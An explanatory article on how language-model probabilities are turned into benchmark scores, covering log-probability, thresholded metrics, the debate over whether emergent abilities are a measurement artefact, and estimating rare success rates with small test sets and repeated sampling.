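# Thresholded scores, log-probability and behaviour that seems absent in small language models

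## How a model's output becomes a score

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers mostly judge what it can do by scoring the answers it writes, but those answers can be a poor guide to the probabilities behind them. For *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a logic test of 1,200 questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It answered YES to every question, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. Even so, its probabilities usually favoured YES more strongly when YES was correct.

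Results of this kind, zero or exactly chance, are common among small language models, here meaning those with a few million to about 8 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Reports of "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones, depend on how the results are interpreted. So do reports that a small model contains something that resembles an ability but shows no sign of it in its answers. Both disputes depend on how a model's internal state is turned into a reported score.

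### From activations to text

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel between the model's components. The values at any point in this process are the model's activations.

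After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a logit, a raw score for how well it would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the whole calculation as $P(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xU)$, where $x$ is the final vector and $U$ is the matrix.

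Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, and the model gave "Sydney" a logit of 3.0, "Canberra" 2.5, "Melbourne" 1.0 and "a" 0.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.56, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.03. Sydney, the wrong answer, is the most likely token, but Canberra, the right one, still gets about a third of the probability.

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −1.08 for "Canberra". Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. If the vocabulary split the city's name into two fragments, with probabilities of 0.34 and then 0.9, the log-probability of the whole name would be −1.08 − 0.11 = −1.19. To compare two particular answers, researchers often use the margin instead, which is the logit of one answer token minus the logit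 of the other. "Canberra" has a margin of −0.5 over "Sydney", which is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, since the softmax total cancels out.

To turn these probabilities into text, a decoding rule has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which here is "Sydney". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "Canberra" about a third of the time. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, if the most probable token has a probability of 0.45, sampling will pick a different token more often than not.

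The chosen token joins the prompt and the model runs again. This repeats until the model emits a stop marker or reaches a length limit, so early choices constrain later ones. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the correct answer is more probable as a whole string. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason not to infer what a model knows from a single generated answer.

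### From text to a number

Exact match, the simplest way to score a finished string, gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. If the target is "Canberra", then "Sydney" scores 0, and so does "Canberra, of course" unless the evaluator first extracts the answer with a pattern-matching rule. Extraction rules help, but they create their own problems because models format their answers differently. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, nobody can separate a model's compliance with the format from the correctness of its answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), scores can drop sharply when the expected format differs from the way a model writes.

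Multiple-choice tests often don't require the model to generate text. In the standard procedure that Biderman and colleagues set out, the evaluator computes the log-probability of each option given the question and treats the most probable option as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct. A model can be marked correct even if it is unlikely to write any of the options, because the evaluator compares them only with each other.

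Restricting the comparison to the listed options can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the calculation into steps. It starts from the log-probability of the correct option and converts that into a probability over the whole vocabulary. It then discards everything outside the list of options and rescales the rest so that the options' shares add up to one. The last step checks which option has the largest share. In the invented example, with Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne as options, Canberra's share is 0.35 and the model gets the question wrong. Removing Sydney from the list raises Canberra's share to 0.82, and the model gets the question right.

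An evaluator who wants to keep more detail can stop before the last step. The Brier score takes the difference between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the squares, so a lower score is better. The table below applies several scores to the same question, first with the logits above and then with Canberra's logit raised slightly.

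| Score for "Canberra" | Logit 2.5 | Logit 2.9 | Logit 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.08 | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Margin over "Sydney" | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Share among three options | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The upper four rows are continuous metrics, which change a little when the probabilities change a little. The lower two are thresholded metrics, which depend only on whether the answer passes a threshold. Most of the improvement happens before either thresholded metric changes.

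Schaeffer and colleagues found that real benchmarks also lose information as a model's output is turned into a score. They measured how closely each question's score tracked the computing power spent on training, across several families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options lowered that share to 40%, and scoring by accuracy lowered it further.

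Log-probability is not the right score for every purpose. People use models by reading what they write, and Biderman and colleagues accept that scoring generated text tests this use more directly. They recommend log-probability mainly for smaller or weaker models, and for models not trained to follow instructions, because these can rank answers sensibly even when they write poor ones.

### Three places where something can be present

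An ability, or a trace of one, can show up in a model's internal state, in its output distribution (the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations) or in the text it generates. These are different findings and have to be measured differently.

Researchers usually measure a model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. For example, they might collect activations from a few hundred sentences about cities, half of them naming a capital, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on cities outside its training set, the activations carry information about which cities are capitals, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues stress this limit and add that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

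Researchers intervene on a model to find out what it does use. Ablation means switching off an internal component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measuring how the model's output changes. A circuit is a set of components that such interventions show to carry out part of a computation. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks every token with the identity of the token before it. A second head attends to the position marked with B, which holds C, and raises C's logit. Ablating either head in a very small model should make the prediction worse.

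Measuring a model's output distribution requires only access to its probabilities, not a probe or changes to its internals. A common method compares the probabilities of two strings that differ in one respect. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used pairs that differ in which word carries the stress. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", a competent model should assign a higher probability to "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" than to "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". All seventeen models in the study, from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, did better than chance. The smaller models did much worse when asked directly which sentence was better.

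Pasternak scored the direct questions from probabilities too, comparing the probability of "A" with that of "B", or "Yes" with "No". The gap is therefore between two questions put to the same output distribution, not between probabilities and text. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, offer the most likely explanation. Performance depends on both what a model has learned and its ability to handle the task as posed, and they found that more demanding formats reduced performance most in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

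In the simplest setting, where the model must answer with one of two tokens, Villuri and colleagues show that the final activations determine the margin, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. Each step can lose information about the correct verdict but cannot add any. Longer answers are more complicated, because the model processes its own earlier tokens and may work something out along the way. Evaluators who look only at the first token can also misjudge what the full answer will be. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports 30.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model when the first token's probabilities decide the answer, against 50.8% when the written answer is used. A finding about "the output distribution" should therefore specify which tokens it covers and at which position.

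Studies that compare a model's internal state directly with its written answer leave out the token probabilities in between. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels for a query right 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's written classification. The comparison alone can't show whether this gap arises before the logits or after them. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, count anything that can be extracted from a model's token probabilities as external knowledge. They use the term "hidden knowledge" only when a score based on internal activations ranks answers better than every external score they tried.

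### Two claims about absence

The first claim is that *the small model lacks this behaviour*. The evidence is usually that its emitted text scores zero or at chance. Such a score shows only that the model did no better than chance in a certain number of attempts, with one prompt, one decoding rule and one way of marking. The claim may still be true, since there are many things small models can't do, but it needs an argument that the steps between the logits and the score did not hide the behaviour.

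Interpretability researchers who find a probe result or a circuit in a model that fails the task make a stronger claim, that the internal signal has no behavioural counterpart. This means that no difference in the model's emitted outputs or output probabilities corresponds to the signal. The claim has every weakness of the claim that a behaviour is missing, since an overly strict string match, too few samples or a fixed preference for YES can hide the counterpart just as they can hide the ability. It also assumes that the signal is real, when the signal might be an artefact of the probe.

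The evidence for a circuit usually already includes a behavioural score. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the difference in some output metric with and without it, and the researcher chooses the metric. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists as one assumption of such experiments that the metric reflects the property of interest. That assumption is doubtful when the model fails the task. Suppose an ablation lowers Canberra's logit from 2.5 to 1.5. Greedy decoding produces "Sydney" before and after, so exact match is 0 both times and the component appears to do nothing, even though Sydney's lead over Canberra has tripled. One common measure of how necessary a component is, the fraction of performance lost without it, is undefined here because it divides by the original performance, which is zero.

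## Scoring whole answers as right or wrong

A one-token answer can go from wrong to right after a small change in its logit. Exact match gives a longer answer no credit unless every token is right. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University used this fact to challenge the well-known finding that some abilities appear suddenly as language models get larger.

### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises well above chance.

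Many of Wei and colleagues' examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers across the field. On its arithmetic task, which includes three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can distinguish the senses of a word, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters with no major change of architecture. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

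Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because of better training data. They also warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues checked whether the smaller models were improving in a way that the usual scores missed. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence, they plotted the usual score alongside the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. The loss fell on all six tasks, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters where the usual scores were close to random, so the smaller models were improving. The paper therefore already contained the main observation behind the later criticism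 of it. Wei and colleagues still called the abilities emergent, because they couldn't predict from the loss curves where the scores would rise.

A second result, in the appendix, has received much less attention. For the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separately. Both rose as the models grew, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. The two curves separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. A falling loss on the correct answer therefore did not show that the smaller models were getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

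### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. The argument won Schaeffer and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. It starts from scaling laws, the observation that a network's average loss falls steadily as its developers add parameters, data or computing power. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, $N$:

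$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\quad \alpha < 0$$

Since this loss is a negative log-probability, undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the correct token:

$$p(N) = \exp\bigl(-\ell(N)\bigr)$$

Now suppose that the answer is $L$ tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent of one another, then the chance of getting them all right is

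$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p(N)^{L} = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

The table works this out for an answer of five tokens.

| Probability of each correct token | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Exact match on five tokens | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Logarithm of exact match | −6.02 | −2.55 | −0.53 | −0.10 |
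| Expected number of wrong tokens | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Raising the model's probability of getting each token right, $p$, from 0.3 to 0.6 increases exact match by less than 8 percentage points, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 increases exact match by 51. The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls by 1.5 both times. The logarithm of exact match is $L \log p$, five times the log-probability of a single token, so it improves in proportion to that log-probability. A plot of exact match therefore shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, while a plot of its logarithm shows the improvement from the start.

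Longer answers make the score climb more steeply when it is plotted against $p$, but not when it is plotted against the logarithm of model size, as researchers usually do. A set of Stanford seminar slides, the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), rewrites the formula as $y = \exp(-Ae^{-ax})$, where $x$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters and $a$ is $-\alpha$. The length of the answer affects only $A$, and changing $A$ shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. If $\alpha$ were −0.5, a five-token answer would need a model 25 times larger to reach the same score as a one-token answer. Long answers look more "emergent" because more of the models researchers have are on the flat part of the curve.

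Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities is always correct as long as each probability is conditional on the correct earlier tokens. The problem is using a single number, $p$, for every token of every question.

When two four-digit numbers have a five-digit sum, the first digit of the sum is always 1, and the last depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that had learned these two facts and guessed the three digits in between would get 46% of its digits right on average. The formula would predict an exact match of about 2%, but the true figure would be 0.1%. Differences between questions can instead make the formula's prediction too low. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99 on half the questions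 and 0.21 on the rest, the average would be 0.6, but exact match would be about 48%, six times the figure in the table.

The formula also assumes that the model samples its tokens. Under greedy decoding, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.6 would score 100%, since no rival token could have more than 0.4. For greedy outputs, $p$ has to mean the share of tokens that the model gets right. Multiplying many probabilities can still turn steady progress into a late rise, but these limits make the formula unreliable for predicting exact scores on a real task.

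Multiple-choice accuracy needs a separate explanation, because each question requires only one correct choice and so no power of $L$ is involved. Here the argument relies on the threshold, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies as the mechanism behind many explanations of this kind. A threshold explains a jump on one question, but it doesn't fully explain a jump in the average over hundreds of questions. The average would climb gradually if the questions crossed their thresholds at very different model sizes. It jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the existence of a threshold doesn't explain why they would.

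### Rescoring the evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available to the public. These had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so three of the four were small language models. The researchers gave each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with size. The number of edits grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the theory predicts. A larger test set also showed that even the smallest models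 had above-chance accuracy.

Both metrics scored the same outputs, so the difference between the curves can only come from the scoring. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but wrong in only one token. They are right about arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed edit distance mainly to approximate the rate of errors per token, which it tracks quite well. A more serious weakness is that each curve has only four points, one per model, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one down. Performance could change a great deal between those two sizes and the line could still look smooth.

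The second test checked whether emergence was concentrated in particular metrics. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of them ever showed emergence by an automatic measure of sudden improvement. Berti and colleagues think the cut-off for this measure was too strict, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would fall far short of it. But Schaeffer and colleagues also used the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent by hand, which avoids that problem. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

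This is suggestive, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks use the two metrics. If nine in ten tasks used them, about nine in ten emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metrics played no part in causing emergence. The choice of metric also depends on the task. Wei and colleagues point out that exact match is the only sensible way to score word unscrambling, because a nearly correct answer has little meaning.

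They had also tried metrics that give partial credit. On three BIG-Bench tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under every metric supplied with the benchmark, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word output that matches its reference perfectly scores 0 because it contains no run of four. A metric can therefore give partial credit and still turn steady improvement into a jump. This weakens the evidence from the appendix but does not refute it, since some jumps persist under continuous metrics.

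For the third test they used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had made available. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. However, the Brier score has its own faults, and by Berti and colleagues' count the test covered only three tasks, which is weak evidence for a claim about emergent abilities in general.

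Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks that process images, where nobody had reported it. They trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score rose suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but the evidence on whether it did so in language models comes from the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs.

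### Whether partial credit matters

The most common objection to partial credit is that people usually want the whole answer. Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and any rule that gave 37 partial credit for being closer than −2.591 would be arbitrary and wouldn't help anyone who needs the sum. Wei adds that researchers work to improve whatever their benchmarks measure, so benchmarks should measure what people care about.

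The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops the objection in the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become gradual under another metric, but he denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. He argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of steps in which one mistake can ruin the rest.

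Here the power of $L$ comes from the task as well as the metric. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step argument without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. An evaluator who reported only the success rate per step would hide this difference, which matters to anyone who depends on the result.

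*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads Schaeffer and colleagues as objecting to the inference that a jump in the score reflects an unpredictable change in the model. They don't say that exact match is a bad metric. Researchers can still use it, and the paper advises those who do to collect enough test data to measure low success rates. The reply to Wei is therefore that the value of a correct sum has no bearing on how the model came to produce it, and that a sudden rise in correct answers doesn't show that the model itself changed suddenly.

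This seems right, though incomplete, and the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under other metrics, and says a smooth metric would be very valuable if it allowed researchers to predict exact match. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in the published paper that language models may have emergent abilities. They describe metric choice as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and allow that other abilities may appear abruptly for other reasons. They also accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's own judgments have thresholds.

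Some of the publicity was less careful. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI news article about the preprint, Schaeffer said that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. According to the article, readers need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident, and Schaeffer said that "we should be able to see it coming". The four tests do not support that forecast.

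### Three claims in one word

Calling an ability a "mirage" can mean that it develops gradually, that researchers could have predicted it, or that small models already have it. People on both sides of the debate often switch between these claims, but the evidence for them is quite different.

The claim that the change is gradual has the best support. On the GPT-3 arithmetic tasks and a few LaMDA tasks, the jump in scores depended on the metric. Wei and colleagues' loss curves also suggest gradual change for small models, although on their three written-answer tasks the loss curve bent at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. Barez and colleagues' summary, that metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not others, is now a fair one.

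Predicting an ability is harder than showing afterwards that it developed gradually. The predictions that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on GPT-3 did not include forecasting a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones. Koyejo nevertheless said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for". In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

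Berti and colleagues report GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, which looks like emergence on a graph. The power-law formula, fitted to the first two figures alone, predicts about 72% for the largest model, fairly close to the reported 80%. But if the smallest model had scored 2%, the same calculation would have predicted 56%. A score of zero would have made the calculation impossible, because zero has no logarithm. A forecast made in hindsight from two rounded numbers also proves very little, particularly on a task chosen because its answers divide easily into digits. Barak worries that for many real tasks nobody knows the right steps to measure until a model has already solved them.

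Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to prediction in 2024 with other co-authors, asking why multiple-choice accuracy was still so hard to forecast. They traced the difficulty to the probability that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three options, but wrong if it puts all of it on one. To predict accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict how probability moves among the wrong options on each question. They found that the probability on the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct one.

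These fluctuations don't cancel out in the average, and the Brier score, which also depends on the wrong options, did not restore the lost predictability. This result is considerably weaker than the mirage paper's 2023 claim that the Brier score makes improvement smooth and predictable. There has been progress on other tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites PassUntil, which uses small models to predict the probability that a larger one will solve a particular problem. So forecasting is possible in some settings, but a smooth curve alone does not guarantee it.

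The claim that small models already have the ability matters most for deciding whether a behaviour is absent, but it has the weakest support. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this claim when they say that too little test data makes small models appear wholly unable to do a task. They are right in one sense. A model that gets each of five digits right with probability 0.3 is certainly not guessing, since it produces the correct answer about once in 400 attempts, more than 200 times the rate of random digits.

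It may not be adding either. The model in the earlier example started five-digit sums with 1 and worked out the last digit, which got nearly half its digits right without ever carrying. Its edit distance and log-probability would both be much better than chance, and would improve further if it learned to stop after five digits. This is all real progress, and an evaluator who saw only exact match would miss it. But it would be odd to say that the model could already add four-digit numbers and that exact match failed to show it.

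Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice results are a real example of the same problem. The log-probability of the correct options rose in models that still scored at chance, but so did the log-probability of the incorrect ones. Those models had learned something that made all the listed answers more likely, perhaps just the form an answer should take, but judging by these averages they had not learned to pick out the correct ones.

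A gradual curve can't show whether a large model does the task in the same way as a small one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a theoretical paper that responds to the mirage argument, treats the appearance of a new capability as independent of any metric. A sudden change in a score doesn't prove that the network has gained a capability, and a smooth average can hide several capabilities that appear at different times. According to the paper, the only way to find out whether a network has gained one is to examine what has changed inside it. A partial score from a small model is a reason to look for the beginnings of an ability, but someone still has to work out which part of the task the model got credit for.

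## Too few trials to see a rare success

A model that gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.3 has a success rate of about 0.0024 on the whole answer. On a test of 300 questions, it would get fewer than one right on average, and the chance that it gets none right is $(1-0.0024)^{300}$, or 49%. A score of zero would be misleading here because the test is too short to reliably detect the model's rare exact matches, not because exact match gives no partial credit.

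### What a score of zero rules out

The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest success probability it can distinguish from zero. In the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues set it at one divided by the number of test questions, because a score on 300 questions can only be a multiple of 1/300. The practical limit is about three times larger, because a model that can succeed may still fail every trial by chance. A model with success probability $p$ fails $n$ independent trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ trials without a success, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is therefore about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications,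 for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Trials without a success | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.0024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 79% |
| 300 | 1% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.07% |

Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same question every time, so only new questions add trials. Repeating a question also adds trials when answers are sampled, but 300 attempts at one sum give little evidence about other sums.

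Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a small test set distorts accuracy more than it distorts a per-token score. The 300 answers in the example contain 1,500 tokens, and about 450 of those would be right, so the token score would clearly be above zero. To test whether the smaller GPT-3 models really had zero accuracy, they generated more arithmetic problems and kept the same metric. All four models, including the smallest, then scored above chance on both multiplication and addition. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their formula for exact match predicts.

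This argument against the reported zeros is stronger than the one from edit distance because it doesn't depend on changing the metric. But performing above chance takes very little ability here, since five random digits match a five-digit sum only once in 100,000 attempts. Even a model that could predict only the first and last digits of each sum, and guessed the other three at random, would be right 100 times as often.

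### Sampling until an answer passes

Many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. HumanEval, a standard programming test, has 164 problems. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured lower success rates by asking each question many times. In a pilot experiment, they gave four small open models two BIG-Bench tasks, identifying films from emoji and reasoning about dates, and drew up to 10,000 answers to each question. The tasks were hard for models of this size, but most questions eventually got a correct answer.

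Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples answers one at a time and checks each until $r$ have passed. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Easy questions need only a few attempts, which leaves more computing power for hard ones. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts (10,000 on HumanEval) if too few answers had passed. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would require removing that cap.

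They then trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and ordinary text. They could now measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size in a range where a conventional test scores every model at zero.

### A scaling law for tasks, and its exceptions

With rates above zero for small models, Hu and colleagues could try to forecast a larger one. Their task scaling law gives the success rate of a model with $N$ parameters as

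$$\mathrm{PU}(N) \approx \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right), \qquad c, \alpha > 0$$

This is the mirage paper's exact-match formula with the length of the answer absorbed into $c$. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log \mathrm{PU}) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

The derivation assumes that one answer string accounts for most of the successes, that a good enough model could reach certainty, and that the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate. Hu and colleagues fitted the line to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the score of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They also tried a separate curve for each question, since the success rate on easy questions approaches 100% while the rate on hard ones is still near zero.

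| Task and training data | Measured | Predicted, one curve for the test | Predicted, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result, a prediction of HumanEval performance to within 0.05%, comes from the top row. That error is relative to the measured score, and the absolute gap is only 0.003 percentage points. It is also the best of four predictions, and the worst of the per-question predictions missed by 19%. Some of the precision must be luck, because even with 1,600 samples for each of the 164 problems, random variation would typically move the measured score by several tenths of a percent of its value. Where a problem had too few successes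 to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues used log-probability, predicting the problem's success rate from the model's loss on a reference solution.

Predicting performance to within a few percent on a task where small models barely score is still an achievement, and the original emergence claims gave no reason to expect it. Berti and colleagues object that the largest model had only 2.4 billion parameters, so the law may not hold at the sizes where emergence is mostly reported. This objection matters for forecasting large models, but much less for deciding whether a small model that scores zero lacks the ability.

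Some tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the graph of $\log(-\log \mathrm{PU})$ against $\log N$ curved downwards, which means that performance improved faster and faster relative to the law. They call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, one or both of the smallest models had no successes, even with 100,000 attempts per question. With 20 questions to a task, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1.5 in a million on the average success rate, far tighter than the bound a score of zero usually gives.

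Hu and colleagues show that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the scaling law. The slowest step would eventually hold back the whole chain, so the graph would curve the other way. (A long chain can still produce a late rise on an ordinary graph of accuracy.) They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit that improves quickly with size overtakes one that improves slowly. A curve built from two circuits fit the data better than the straight line, but it has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, and there were only seven model sizes. They call their own test of this idea superficial. The evidence for the acceleration, which remained at finer resolution, is stronger than the evidence for their explanation.

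### The error in a rare success

Hu and colleagues justify $r/K$ by proving that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. That doesn't make it right on average. If the evaluator stops at the first success, the average of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

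For small $p$, this estimate is too high by a factor of about $\ln(1/p)$. A true rate of 0.0024 comes out six times too high on average, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 more than eleven times too high. This is because a model that gets lucky on its second attempt scores 0.5, however rarely it would succeed again. Stopping at the first success inflates the smallest rates most, so it makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. With $r = 2$, the factor is about 2.

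An old remedy is to keep sampling until a fixed number of successes, $r$, has occurred, then estimate the success rate from the number of trials, $K$. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits J. B. S. Haldane with the estimator $(r-1)/(K-1)$, which is correct on average for any $r$ of at least 2 but very noisy when $r$ is small. By Mendo's formula, the average absolute error for a rare event approaches 74% of the true rate at $r = 2$ and 26% at $r = 10$.

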